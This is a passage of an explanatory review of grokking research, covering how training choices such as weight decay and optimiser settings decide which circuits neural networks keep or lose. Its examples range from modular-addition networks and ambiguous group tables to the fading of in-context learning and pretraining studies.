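The result is 256 if all 256 neurons have outgoing weights of equal size, and 1 if only one neuron has nonzero outgoing weights. The standard method gave about 154, with about 84 neurons nearly unused.

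Sager and colleagues then rescaled the gradients so that every neuron in the layer received a gradient of the same size. The effective number rose to about 254. The networks still used waves to add, and their parameter norm and the gap between the correct logit and the highest incorrect one changed by no more than a few percent. Test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. Since the two kinds of network produced similar logits with a similar norm, circuit efficiency gives little reason to expect one over the other.

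The difference comes from the balance between gradient and decay in each neuron. Under Adam, the penalty acts most strongly on weights with small gradients, so neurons with small gradients shrink. When Sager and colleagues adjusted only the penalty for each neuron and left the gradients unchanged, they got the same even distribution. The form of weight decay matters. A transformer trained with AdamW, with no decay on its normalisation weights, already had an effective number of neurons equal to 91% of its total.

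In the standard runs, almost all the neurons were in use when the network first fitted the training set. The solution became concentrated in fewer neurons during the delay before generalisation and then barely changed. But when Sager and colleagues switched a network that had already grokked to equal gradients, the effective share of neurons rose from 60% to above 95% within 300 epochs, while test accuracy stayed above 98%. Training can therefore change which neurons carry out a network's algorithm without changing the algorithm itself.

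Which solution survives affects what the network can learn next. The concentrated networks took 640 epochs to learn subtraction, compared with 1,540 for the distributed ones and 1,410 for new networks. Removing the nearly unused neurons beforehand eliminated about two thirds of the concentrated networks' advantage over the distributed ones, so neurons that contribute almost nothing to the present task can still help the network learn a related one.

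### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong and colleagues, who had found the Clock with ordinary attention and the Pizza with constant attention, also trained networks with mixtures of the two:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

The attention rate α sets how much a network uses its ordinary attention matrix M rather than J, a matrix of ones. Among networks with circular embeddings, those with a low attention rate mostly learned the Pizza and those with a high rate mostly learned the Clock. The switch was fairly sharp and happened at higher attention rates in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues explain that the Clock has to multiply the two inputs, which attention makes easier. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute easily. Wider layers give the neurons more capacity, which favours the Pizza.

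The Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues analysed had six circles in its embedding, but it relied mainly on three. The other three covered the pairs of numbers that the first three handled badly, but on their own gave only 16.7% accuracy. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the second set formed early to compensate for these weaknesses, and that weight decay later reduced its role. The second set remained visible in the embedding, much like the barely used sixth frequency in Nanda and colleagues' network.

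More recent work disputes that the Clock and the Pizza are separate algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, grouped neurons by frequency and studied the shape formed by each group's inputs over all pairs of numbers. They model each neuron's input as

cos(w_k a + φ_a) + cos(w_k b + φ_b)

If every neuron has the same phase for a and b, the group's inputs form a flat disc, as in the Pizza. If the phases are independent, they form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Neither shape is the circle that the Clock requires at this stage.

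Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the original Clock and Pizza networks and found almost the same disc in both. In hundreds of newly trained networks, the two kinds of attention produced very similar distributions of phases. An MLP that received the two embeddings side by side formed a torus instead. They conclude that the pure Clock does not arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, also found similar neurons in both networks. In the Pizza network, for example, neurons with frequency 15 that responded strongly to a number *a* also responded to *a* + 4 and *a* − 4, because 59/15 is about 4.

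These results weaken the claim that attention selects between two entirely different mechanisms, but they do not make the networks identical. Zhong and colleagues had measured how much of the correct logit's variation was independent of the distance between a and b, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock. Two networks can begin the computation in the same way and still differ in later layers. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used modulus 59 and very weak weight decay, and they did not reanalyse Nanda and colleagues' main network.

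### Training data that fit two rules

All these solutions give the same answers on the whole addition table. A harder case is when two general rules agree on the training set but disagree elsewhere. This case is closer to the concern about learned goals, since training data might fit more than one goal.

Finite groups can be used to test this precisely. Each of the 120 reorderings in S₅ can be written as an even reordering plus a switch, which is on if the reordering also includes one particular swap. When you combine two elements of S₅ and the first has its switch on, the swap alters the second element's even part. Leaving out that alteration gives a different group, A₅ × Z₂, on the same 120 elements. The two groups' multiplication tables agree on 7,920 of their 14,400 entries, or 55%. Training a network on only those entries gives it no information about which group is correct.

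Of 100 networks trained on the shared entries, about 90% learned neither group completely. About 4% learned S₅ and 6% learned A₅ × Z₂, a difference too small to show a preference. In a larger experiment, 10,000 networks trained on the entries shared by S₄ (the reorderings of four objects) and A₄ × Z₂. Of these, 93% learned neither group, 6.5% learned S₄ and 0.5% learned A₄ × Z₂. This thirteenfold difference is clear evidence that some rules are easier to reach than others.

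The networks that learned S₄ tended to have a lower training loss and a smaller parameter norm, as circuit efficiency would predict. They also had a lower local learning coefficient, which estimates a solution's complexity from how many ways the weights can change without raising the loss much. But these measures were correlated with one another, so the experiment can't show which of them matters. Many networks with low values had learned neither group, and may have found some other simple rule.

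To find out when a network's final rule becomes fixed, the experimenters added small random changes to its weights at regular points in training and let training continue. At the start, these changes could alter which rule the network learned. The outcome became stable later, but still well before the network's answers outside the training set revealed it. One network that ended with S₅ briefly moved towards the other group around epoch 600, when it was again more sensitive to changes.

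Once networks had learned either group completely, their answers stopped changing, while many networks that had learned neither kept changing their answers outside the training set. However, some networks first learned S₅ from a random sample of its full table and then continued training on only the entries the two groups share. About 7% of these partly lost the rule while keeping perfect accuracy on the shared entries, and a few later recovered it. When networks started with A₅ × Z₂ instead, about 8% partly lost the rule. So a rule can weaken when the training data no longer distinguish it from an alternative, even if they contain no examples that contradict it.

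A similar ambiguity arises with sequences of brackets. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), transformers could classify the training sequences by checking either that the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal or that the brackets were properly nested. Only three transformers fully followed the nesting rule on sequences where the two rules disagree. Networks that settled on this rule often did so long after they had mastered the training task. Most networks first rejected the ambiguous sequences, as the nesting rule requires, but they rarely settled on that rule straight away, so early behaviour was a poor guide to later behaviour. The paper attributes the early rejections to the greater variety of negative training examples. If so, the networks had not yet learned about nesting.

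### How much depends on chance

Path dependence is the degree to which a network's final state depends on its initialisation and the order of its training. It can be strong for one property of a network and weak for another.

The time to grok usually varies little between random starts. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* repeated ten configurations with five starts each and found a median variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of 8% within a configuration. The largest variation, 18%, occurred at a weight decay of 0.1, close to the boundary between grokking and memorisation, where chance can determine whether a network groks before training ends.

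Even rounding can affect whether a network groks. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) studied networks with about 12,000 weights and varied the rounding by changing the order in which the computer added numbers, or the device it ran on. Some networks that had grokked no longer did, and others began to, but the average rate of grokking did not detectably change. An experimenter could therefore predict what share of networks will generalise, but not whether a particular run will.

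Much of this variation does not show up in final performance. In *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), the scale of the starting weights determined whether networks generalised late or without a delay. On modular addition, every run reached 100% accuracy, and the final losses were within 5% of each other. These accuracies and losses would not distinguish networks with different frequencies or different numbers of active neurons.

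### Efficiency and early advantage

Efficiency seems to matter most when one solution is much more efficient than another, as with a lookup table and a rule on a large enough training set. It also favours combinations of frequencies that separate the answers well. When solutions are similarly efficient, the starting weights and the learning rule have more influence. The intervention on single frequencies shows this directly, but because those frequencies are equally efficient, an early advantage is especially likely to matter there.

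There is less evidence about solutions that differ in efficiency. Efficiency could explain the preference for S₄, but S₄ may also be easier to learn. Chughtai and colleagues' S₅ networks, however, favoured the less efficient of two related matrix representations, so a modest advantage in efficiency does not always overcome a slower start. None of these experiments gives a less efficient solution a measured head start to test how large a lead it needs to survive continued weight decay.

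## Can a generalising circuit be lost again?

Some networks that had learned S₅ partly lost the rule after further training on ambiguous data. Under some conditions, losing a generalising circuit is the normal outcome. Researchers have caused it by removing training data, by training for millions of steps without weight decay, and by using too much weight decay.

### Ungrokking

Varma and colleagues reasoned that if the amount of training data determines which circuit is more efficient, removing data should reverse grokking. They trained one-layer transformers to perfect accuracy on the whole addition table for modulus 113, then continued training on a small part of the table and measured accuracy on the rest. When the remaining training set was well below the critical dataset size, at which the two circuits are equally efficient, test accuracy fell almost to zero, which they call ungrokking.

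The generalising circuit still gets every sum in the smaller training set right, so there are no training mistakes to correct. But memorising so few sums takes a much smaller weight norm than memorising all of them, so weight decay now favours memorisation over the generalising circuit.

Neural networks often lose an old skill when they train on something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Varma and colleagues treat ungrokking as a special case of it, but their theory makes three more specific predictions:

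- Final test accuracy should drop sharply around the critical size, instead of declining gradually as the training set shrinks.
- Removing examples should be enough to cause the loss, whereas catastrophic forgetting typically involves new examples.
- Final test accuracy should not depend on the strength of weight decay.

The experiments confirmed all three. Varma and colleagues plotted final test accuracy against the size of the reduced training set for a range of weight decays, and the curves almost coincided. They found similar results on other tasks.

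The sums left out in the second stage had all been in the training set during the first, so training on an example did not stop the network from getting it wrong later.

Ungrokking also shows that a network can switch away from a circuit it has already learned. In the simplified model with κ = 4, moving a little strength to a new circuit raises the total norm, which could prevent a switch even when the new circuit is more efficient. The ungrokked networks started with a fully working generalising circuit and switched anyway. Perhaps a trace of the lookup table remained for training to build on, or the two circuits shared weights in ways the model leaves out.

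### Semi-grokking

Near the critical size, neither circuit has a clear advantage. Training might then end with one of them or a mixture of both, and the theory does not predict which. A mixture would appear as semi-grokking, a late rise to intermediate test accuracy.

To look for semi-grokking, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch, using ten random starts at each of 20 training set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 sums. They chose sizes slightly above their estimate of the typical critical size because networks take far longer to grok on smaller training sets. They relied on chance variation between networks to make the two circuits about equally efficient in some runs. At least six runs clearly showed semi-grokking, and one of them ended at 83% test accuracy.

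These six runs may not have reached their final state. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs, or went through several plateaus, before they generalised completely. Varma and colleagues suspect that each rise in accuracy came from a more efficient generalising circuit that had taken longer to learn. They guess that many of the semi-grokking runs would also have generalised completely with more training. The experiment is good evidence that partial generalisation can last a very long time, but weaker evidence that it is stable.

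### Anti-grokking

A network can also lose test accuracy when its training data stay the same. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) trained an MLP to recognise handwritten digits, using only 1,000 images from the MNIST dataset, 100 of each digit. The network had two hidden layers of 200 neurons, and its starting weights were eight times the usual size. They used AdamW without weight decay and trained for ten million steps, or two million passes through the training set.

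Training accuracy was perfect by step 100,000. Test accuracy rose mostly after that and peaked around step 1,000,000. It then fell to about 50% by the end of the run, while training accuracy stayed perfect. Prakash and Martin call this late decline anti-grokking.

*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports the same pattern in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. Test accuracy averaged 97% across copies of the network saved while it generalised and 68% across those saved during the decline. The abstract overstates the collapse by describing it as a return to chance. Guessing would give about 10% on the digits and less than 1% on modular addition, so both networks still generalised considerably.

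Prakash and Martin (2026) report a third experiment in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*. They trained an eight-layer transformer in the style of GPT-2, an early language model, on a task that Wang and colleagues designed. The network has to learn facts about 2,000 invented entities and combine pairs of those facts. For example, it should infer that Ann's mother works for Carl from the facts that Ann's mother is Beth and that Beth works for Carl. The network first memorised its training inferences, then learned to make new ones, and later lost much of that ability while still getting almost all the training inferences right.

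### The effect of weight decay on anti-grokking

Prakash and Martin repeated the digit experiment with a weight decay of 0.01. Test accuracy fell slightly from its peak and then stayed near that peak for a long time. At their learning rate of 0.0005, this decay has a timescale of 200,000 steps. Ten million steps contain 50 such periods, so even this weak decay had time to affect the network.

The GPT-2-style network had weight decay, but only 0.001, with a learning rate of 0.0001, so decay acts over a timescale of ten million steps. By step 1,500,000, when Prakash and Martin examined the collapse, decay alone would have shrunk a weight by only about 14%. The network had hardly any weight decay, so its decline is compatible with weight decay being protective.

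The cause of anti-grokking is still unclear. As Prakash and Martin point out, Varma and colleagues' theory doesn't predict it, because the theory assumes weight decay. One plausible explanation is that weight changes that leave the training answers correct can build up over millions of steps if nothing shrinks them. The digit network's parameter norm kept rising without weight decay, which fits this explanation, as does the control run. But testing one strength of decay on one task can't show how much is needed to prevent anti-grokking.

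### Looking for the collapse in the weights

Prakash and Martin wanted to detect anti-grokking without test data. Their original measure, α, describes how a layer's squared singular values are distributed. Among the large values, the density at x is roughly proportional to x^(−α), so a smaller α means very large values are more common. In their theory, a well-trained layer has α close to 2, and an α below 2 indicates overfitting.

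In the digit network, average α was 4.0 before generalisation, 2.9 at peak test accuracy and 1.1 after the collapse. But in the modular addition network, α rose from about 2 during the collapse. A fall below 2 is therefore not a general sign of anti-grokking, even in these experiments.

Their later papers rely mainly on what they call Correlation Traps. To find these, they shuffle all the weights in a layer at random, which destroys any pattern but keeps the same set of numbers. If none of the weights is unusually large, nearly all the squared singular values of the shuffled matrix, divided by its number of rows N, should lie below

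s²(1 + 1/√Q)²

Here s is the typical size of a weight and Q is the ratio of rows to columns, with the longer side as the rows. A trap is a value well above this limit. A single large weight a can produce one if a²/N exceeds the limit. In the digit network's second layer, which has 200 rows and 200 columns, the limit is 4s², so one weight about 28 times the typical size would be enough. But Prakash and Martin more often found several large weights together.

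They found no traps in the digit or modular addition networks before the collapse. During the collapse, the modular addition network averaged about five traps per layer. In the digit network without weight decay, the first layer ended with an average of 7.5, compared with 2 in the control run.

Prakash and Martin argue that traps don't simply reflect larger weights. When they perturbed saved copies of the digit network to change the overall norm, they still found no traps in copies from before the collapse and an average of about 4.6 per layer in copies from during it. But the average norm in that test also rose, from about 17 before the collapse to 28 during it, so the test doesn't fully separate traps from larger weights.

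The strongest pattern in the first-layer weights changed from a smooth ring at peak test accuracy to what looked like a particular digit after the collapse. The network had also begun to classify nearly every input that was not a proper digit as a "5", including random noise with the same average brightness and contrast as the images. The general solution seems to have been replaced by a different kind of memorisation from the one before grokking, when the strongest pattern was unstructured.

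Replacing one trap with random numbers reduced the bias towards "5". In most cases, though, removing a trap made little difference or reduced test accuracy further, and sometimes training accuracy too. When Prakash and Martin removed traps and continued training, the traps usually came back. In the networks studied, traps are a marker of the collapse, but these results do not establish that they are its main cause.

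In modular addition, low test accuracy could mean that the network has lost its waves, or that other activity now outweighs them, as the memorising circuit does before cleanup. Counting traps can't distinguish these possibilities, but restricted loss could, because it measures performance using only the key frequencies.

### Too much weight decay

Weight decay can destroy a generalising circuit. Doshi and colleagues trained an MLP with weight decay λ = 20 on data in which some answers were wrong. The network first learned the rule without memorising the wrong answers. Its training and test accuracy then both fell to chance as the weights shrank towards zero, which the researchers call the forgetting phase.

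A network that learns a generalising circuit and then loses it differs from one that never learns under heavy regularisation, although their final accuracies look the same. Doshi and colleagues could tell the two apart only from the whole training curve.

With their learning rate of 0.01, λ = 20 removes a fifth of every weight at each step. Doshi and colleagues saw forgetting only with adaptive optimisers, such as AdamW, and with neurons whose response to small inputs is at least quadratic, like the squaring neurons in this network. They explain the role of squaring through the gradient. For an input weight, the gradient contains the product

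(output − target) × (output weight) × (sum of input weights)

Suppose all the weights are already so small that the output is close to zero. If they shrink to a tenth of their size, the weight decay per step also falls to a tenth. The gradient opposing it depends on a product of weights and falls to about a hundredth, so it weakens faster than the decay.

Cleanup had succeeded at λ = 15, so the margin between successful cleanup and losing the rule entirely was narrow. These runs lasted only 2,000 steps, so they don't show whether the rule would survive a much longer run at λ = 15.

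### Late collapse within the usual range

Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, studied the effects of weak and strong decay in the same kind of network. The main version was a four-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and about 820,000 weights. Verma trained it on half of the addition table for modulus 97, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001.

| Weight decay λ | Typical result |
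|---|---|
| Below about 0.016 | Memorisation, with almost no grokking |
| 0.1 to 2 | 90 to 100% of runs grok, after 1,090 epochs at the low end and 83 at the high end |
| 10 | Collapse, with identical attention patterns in all heads |

Verma fitted a curve to 210 runs and estimated the lower boundary at λ = 0.0158, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0109 to 0.0200. That estimate is far below the critical value near 1 that *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* conjectured. It depends on the task, the network and how long training lasts. When Verma combined four operations and trained for 10,000 epochs, the estimate was 0.0077 for the small transformer. For a four-layer MLP trained on addition, it was 0.0511.

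The upper limit on weight decay also varies between networks, and no single value is safe for all of them. At λ = 1, the small transformer grokked reliably, but one with 85 million weights collapsed within 3,000 epochs.

Even a weight decay that reliably produces grokking may not preserve generalisation. Verma trained 20 small transformers for 20,000 epochs, five at each of four values of weight decay (λ). At the end, all five still generalised at λ = 0.1, four at 0.5, three at 1 and four at 2. In the run Verma studied most closely, at λ = 1, test accuracy fell to 46%.

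Verma concludes that collapse is concentrated at higher weight decay, but four failures in 20 runs are too few to be sure. If the failures had been scattered at random, there would be about a 28% chance that none fell among the five runs at λ = 0.1. Some networks in a related comparison also declined and then recovered before the end, so the number of apparent failures may depend on when the experimenter stops.

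These failures are harder to explain than those of Prakash and Martin's digit network. A lack of weight decay doesn't seem to explain the collapse, since the decay timescale at λ = 1 is 1,000 steps and 20,000 epochs contain at least 20 such periods. A shortage of data doesn't seem to explain it either, since the training set was half of the table and Varma and colleagues put the typical critical size for a similar task below 12%. The collapse affected some random starts and not others, so the course of training must also matter.

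### Attention heads and weight size

To study the collapse, Verma measured how similarly the attention heads in each layer directed their attention. On a scale where 1 means identical, average similarity rose from 0.93 to 0.995 around the time of grokking, then fell to 0.88 while test accuracy stayed high. In the run that ended at 46% accuracy, similarity had returned to 0.99. Accuracy therefore fell as the heads became more alike again, but this does not show which change caused the other.

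To test what drives these differences, Verma compared three groups of networks at λ = 0.015 and 0.05. When the differences were greatest, Verma reset two of the eight heads to random values in one group and reduced the overall weight norm to a typical value in another. The third group trained normally.

At a weight decay of λ = 0.05, resetting the heads lowered the peak difference between them, while reducing the weight norm had no significant effect. Verma measured this difference by how unevenly the heads spread their attention. When the results from both weight decays were combined, the direct comparison between resetting the heads and reducing the norm was inconclusive. The experiment therefore supports the view that the heads' structure matters more than weight size, but mainly at λ = 0.05.

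Neither intervention prevented grokking or changed final test accuracy, so the network could evidently keep or rebuild its general solution after losing the contents of two heads. This also means the experiment did not test whether differences between heads protect a network from late collapse, and Verma does not claim that it did.

Verma also tried to predict the eventual outcome from measurements at epoch 1,000. On 50 new runs, the better of two classifiers scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the 0.85 Verma had set in advance as the minimum for a useful predictor. The most informative measurements were weight decay and the weight norm, so weight size may still matter even though a one-time change to it had little effect.

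### The disagreement over spectral evidence

Verma's late collapse has an accuracy curve like that of anti-grokking, but the weights behave differently. In the run that collapsed, α fell from 2.07 at random initialisation to 1.39 by epoch 500, around the time the network began to generalise. It then stayed at about 1.5 or below for the rest of training, including thousands of epochs with high test accuracy. A low α therefore did not indicate when the collapse would happen.

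The starting value of α is also a problem for a universal threshold. Prakash and Martin associate 2 with a well-trained layer and values above about 5 with random weights, yet Verma's untrained network was close to 2. Differences in layer size or in how the software fits α may explain this, and Verma's full series comes from only one random start. Even so, Verma's result and the rise in α in Prakash and Martin's own modular addition network together make α an unreliable signal of collapse.

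Verma's comparison concerns α, so it does not rule out Correlation Traps as a signal. An independent test would need to count traps in networks that collapse and in networks that keep generalising under the same settings.

### What keeps a generalising circuit in place

Converting the published settings into decay timescales makes it easier to compare the experiments that kept the training data unchanged.

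| Network | Decay timescale in steps | Length of training | State of the general solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit MLP, no decay | None | 10 million steps | Partly lost |
| Digit MLP, λ = 0.01 | 200,000 | 10 million steps | Mostly kept |
| GPT-2-style transformer, λ = 0.001 | 10 million | At least 1.5 million steps | Partly lost |
| Verma's small transformer, λ = 0.1 | 10,000 | 20,000 epochs | Kept in 5 of 5 runs |
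| Verma's small transformer, λ = 1 | 1,000 | 20,000 epochs | Kept in 3 of 5 runs |
| Doshi and colleagues' MLP, λ = 15 | 7 | 2,000 steps | Kept |
| Doshi and colleagues' MLP, λ = 20 | 5 | 2,000 steps | Completely lost |

The outcome depends on more than the decay timescale. Doshi and colleagues' MLP kept the rule with a timescale of seven steps, while Verma's transformer collapsed at λ = 10, where the timescale is 100 steps. The gradient has to rebuild what decay removes, and how well it does this depends on the network and its optimiser.

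Training preserves a generalising circuit only as long as the circuit helps reduce the loss on the current training data. Its accuracy on other examples has no effect. If there is too little data, a lookup table can fit it with smaller weights than the circuit uses. Changes that damage the circuit can also accumulate without affecting the training answers when there is almost no weight decay. If weight decay is too strong, the gradient can't maintain even a circuit that is necessary for fitting the training data.

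A network is therefore most likely to keep its general solution if the training set stays well above the critical size and weight decay is strong enough to limit other changes but weak enough for the gradient to counteract. Verma's four failures suggest that even these conditions may not be sufficient if training continues for long enough. Perfect training accuracy does not guarantee that the solution will last either, since it did not predict the losses of generalisation that Prakash and Martin observed in the digit and modular addition networks.

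## Does a comparable cleanup happen in language models?

The networks in grokking experiments usually have one rule to learn and see the same examples many times. A language model's first and longest stage of training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Many of the conditions that lead to cleanup in modular addition are weaker or missing during pretraining.

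### How pretraining differs

Most pretraining runs go through their text roughly once, so memorising a passage lowers the loss less than it would if the training set repeated. Nanda and colleagues saw this on a small scale when their network learned five-digit addition without a delay from an unlimited supply of new problems. Some text does recur, such as famous quotations and software licences, and a model can still lower its loss by memorising it.

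Fresh text also changes which leftover circuits affect the training loss. In grokking experiments, the training loss does not include the errors that a memorising circuit causes on unseen sums. In single-pass pretraining, nearly every batch is new, so a circuit that interferes with predictions on new text raises the training loss straight away, and the gradient can weaken it without weight decay. Weight decay should matter more for circuits that have become unnecessary but do not worsen predictions.

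The loss never reaches zero either. Many words could follow "She opened the", and even a model that gave each one its exact probability would have a positive loss. Pretraining therefore has no long period in which the model fits its data perfectly and only tiny gradients remain.

A language model also needs many circuits, and most probably fall somewhere between lookup tables and fully general rules. A shortcut such as "use a plural verb after a noun ending in s" is simple and works for most sentences. It could stay useful for some text even after the model has learned a better rule.

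The learning rate matters too. Developers usually raise it at the start of pretraining and lower it towards the end, and under AdamW, lowering it also slows weight decay.

### Late generalisation during pretraining

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) looks for grokking in OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts language model with 7 billion weights. Each layer of the model contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token.

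The researchers compared ten copies of the model saved at equal intervals during pretraining. They counted a training example as memorised from the point when its loss became low and stayed low. To measure generalisation, they lightly fine-tuned each copy to follow instructions, then tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry.

The model reached a low loss on different examples at different times. Its accuracy on related test questions rose later, with a longer delay for harder material. Li and colleagues call this local grokking because the model did not begin to generalise on all the material at once.

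They also recorded which experts the model used for each example. After the loss on a group of examples had levelled off, the model routed them through increasingly similar sequences of experts, especially in the early layers, though its choices in the last layer became more varied. The model was still reorganising its processing after the loss had stopped falling. But this is not evidence that an older circuit disappeared, because an expert the model no longer uses for one group of examples still exists and may be used for other text.

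"Memorised" is also a looser term here than in modular addition. Li and colleagues point out that a model that has learned enough from similar text can have a low loss on text it has not yet seen, so a low loss does not show that the model has memorised the text. Their routing measures correlated strongly with test accuracy, but these correlations were calculated from at most ten copies of one model. Two quantities that both change steadily during training will correlate whether or not one affects the other.

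Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that fine-tuning each copy makes it unclear whether the effect comes from pretraining alone. They tested pretrained models directly, using pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

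To imitate a training set and a test set, they searched the pretraining text for the key phrases in each pair. A pair counted as exposed if either phrase, such as "this sketch" or "this sketches", appeared in that text. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights for 2,000 steps and recorded when accuracy reached 80% on the exposed pairs and on the unexposed pairs.

In the three 60-million-weight models, accuracy on the unexposed pairs reached 80% between 100 and 900 steps later than accuracy on the exposed pairs, depending on the grammatical rule and the run. Of the 67 sets of sentences in the full collection, six met the criteria for inclusion, and five of those showed this delay. Most of the excluded sets were too easy or too hard to show a delay within 2,000 steps.

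Random splits of the same sizes did not produce such delays, so group size does not explain them. Word frequency might explain them, because phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words, and a model may learn grammar for common words first. Another reason for doubt is that a pair counted as exposed if its phrase appeared anywhere in the 2,000 steps, so at step 500 the model might not have seen the phrase yet.

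Muckatira and colleagues also took the difference between the model's activations for the correct and incorrect sentence in each pair. The effective rank of these differences generally rose after generalisation, meaning they spread over more directions. Truong had found the opposite trend in the embeddings of networks trained on modular addition. The two results are compatible, since one concerns activations for particular sentences and the other concerns weights, but the rise doesn't support the idea that generalisation in language models comes with compression. A few attention heads also attended more strongly from the changed word to the word that determines its form. None of these measurements tracks whether an older circuit is removed.

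Wang and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on reasoning tasks using synthetic facts, including the fact-combining task that Prakash and Martin later used. According to Li and colleagues, the models learned to reason only after long overfitting, as internal structure formed. This is evidence for a new circuit, but it doesn't show what happened to the memorised answers.

All three studies therefore report a late rise in performance, and the two on pretraining did not measure whether anything was cleaned up.

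### In-context learning that fades

Small transformers that learn to label images provide better evidence of replacement. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compares in-context learning, the ability to use information in the input to do a new task without changing the weights, with in-weights learning, in which the network relies on what it stored during training.

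The main dataset had 1,600 kinds of handwritten character, with 20 images of each. Every training sequence showed eight labelled images and then a ninth without its label. Three of the eight were the same kind of character as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label. Each kind of character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels instead.

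Two tests separated these methods. In one, the characters had new random labels in each sequence, so only copying from the context would work. In the other, no matching character appeared in the context, so the network had to rely on memory.

A 12-layer transformer first learned to copy from the context, then gradually lost this ability over as many as 50 million steps as it came to rely on memory instead. Accuracy on the training sequences stayed at 100% and the training loss kept falling, so neither measure showed that in-context learning was declining. Earlier work by Chan and colleagues used the same settings but stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked.

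With 32 sequences per step, the network was trained on at most 1.6 billion of roughly 10²⁷ possible sequences, so it never completed a pass through the data. But the same 32,000 images and their labels recurred in new combinations. Single-pass training can therefore favour memorisation if parts of the data repeat, as words and facts do in text.

Singh and colleagues describe this result as the opposite of grokking, because the more general method gives way to the more specific one. When they added a penalty on large weights to the loss, in-context learning persisted for as long as they trained, while the small amount of in-weights learning that appeared later faded. They infer that the in-context circuit has a smaller norm than the in-weights circuit. When the penalty was too strong, in-context learning still faded, and in-weights learning never developed.

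The researchers also applied the penalty to one type of layer at a time. Penalising only the attention layers did not stop in-context learning from fading, but penalising only the MLP layers, or only the layers that process the images, slowed the fading. Earlier research had suggested that MLP layers store much of what a network memorises, so the penalty probably protects in-context learning by weakening the memorisation that competes with it. This fits the circuit-efficiency account, although the experiments used only two random starts per setting.

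Without the penalty, memorisation displaces the copying circuit, even though the circuit already gives the right answers. Singh and colleagues suggest this happens because attention never concentrates completely on the matching images, so copying leaves a small error that memorised labels can reduce further. They did not test this explanation.

The fading was slower in wider networks and when the data had more kinds of character. It also came later when some characters were moderately more common than others, as some words are in ordinary language. These properties might explain why nobody had reported the effect in large language models, but the study did not test any.

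### Half of the old circuit survives

A follow-up study, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), found that another method only partly replaced in-context learning. The study used a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs, which was small enough for the researchers to trace both methods.

The network first copied labels from the context using an induction circuit. In this circuit, first-layer heads attach information about each image to the label that follows it. Second-layer heads use this information to find the label that follows a matching image, then copy that label to the output.

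The network's final method combined the two kinds of learning. It still copied a label from the context, but used memory to decide which one. It had memorised which label belonged to each character, but could give that label only if it appeared somewhere in the context. The label could be next to the wrong image.

The second layer hardly changed during the switch, while the first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous position and began attending to their own. To confirm this, the researchers took copies of the network from different points in training and replaced each copy's second layer with the one from the end of training. After a brief initial period, the altered copies behaved much like the originals. When the researchers instead froze the first layer at a given point, the network's behaviour stopped changing from then on.

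The shared layer also explains why in-context learning appeared at all. When only in-context learning could solve the task, a new network learned very slowly. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it a second layer from a network that had already switched to the final method. The researchers call this relationship "coopetition" because the two methods compete for the first layer but help each other through the second.

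They reproduced the pattern in a mathematical model with four vectors, a, b, c and d. In-context learning needs a, b and c, and the final method needs d, b and c. If E₁ and E₂ are the errors of the two methods, the loss is

(E₁ + μ)E₂ + α‖a‖²‖d‖²

The constant μ represents the small error that remains even when in-context learning works as well as it can. The last term represents competition and is zero only if a or d is zero. In their simulation, a has 20 numbers and d has 160, so a grows faster and in-context learning appears first. As d catches up, the last term pushes a back to zero. The vectors b and c remain because both methods need them.

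If μ is zero, in-context learning has no disadvantage, so the model should keep it. The researchers tested this prediction by also including in the context the exact image the network had to label, which made copying easier. In-context learning then persisted in the small transformer and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one.

The reported training settings include no weight decay, so competition for the same heads can remove part of a circuit without it. However, a researcher who tested only the network's behaviour would conclude that in-context learning had disappeared, although half of its circuit was still in use.

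### What weight decay does at larger scale

In language models, the effect of weight decay depends heavily on how often the text repeats. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares next-token models with a billion weights, trained with and without weight decay. On 96 billion tokens of text without repetition, weight decay brought no benefit and slowed learning. On 1 billion tokens repeated 96 times, which is the same amount of training, removing weight decay made the loss on unseen text and the benchmark results much worse.

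One would expect this if weight decay mainly limits memorisation, since repetition makes memorising useful. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also found that the best weight decay rises with repetition. For a model with 30 million weights, the best value reached 1.6 after many repetitions, 16 times the typical 0.1.

Network size also matters. In *Small Enough to Know Everything*, Ootani (2026) trained networks of three sizes on a small addition task, with twelve runs for each setting. At a weight decay of 0.1, every run grokked. At 0.01, ten of the twelve runs grokked with 12,000 weights, eight with 1 million and one with 50 million. Every run stopped after 15,000 epochs, so the large networks may have needed longer. These networks learned addition rather than language, but the result suggests that a weak decay that works in a tiny network may not work as quickly in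 a larger one.

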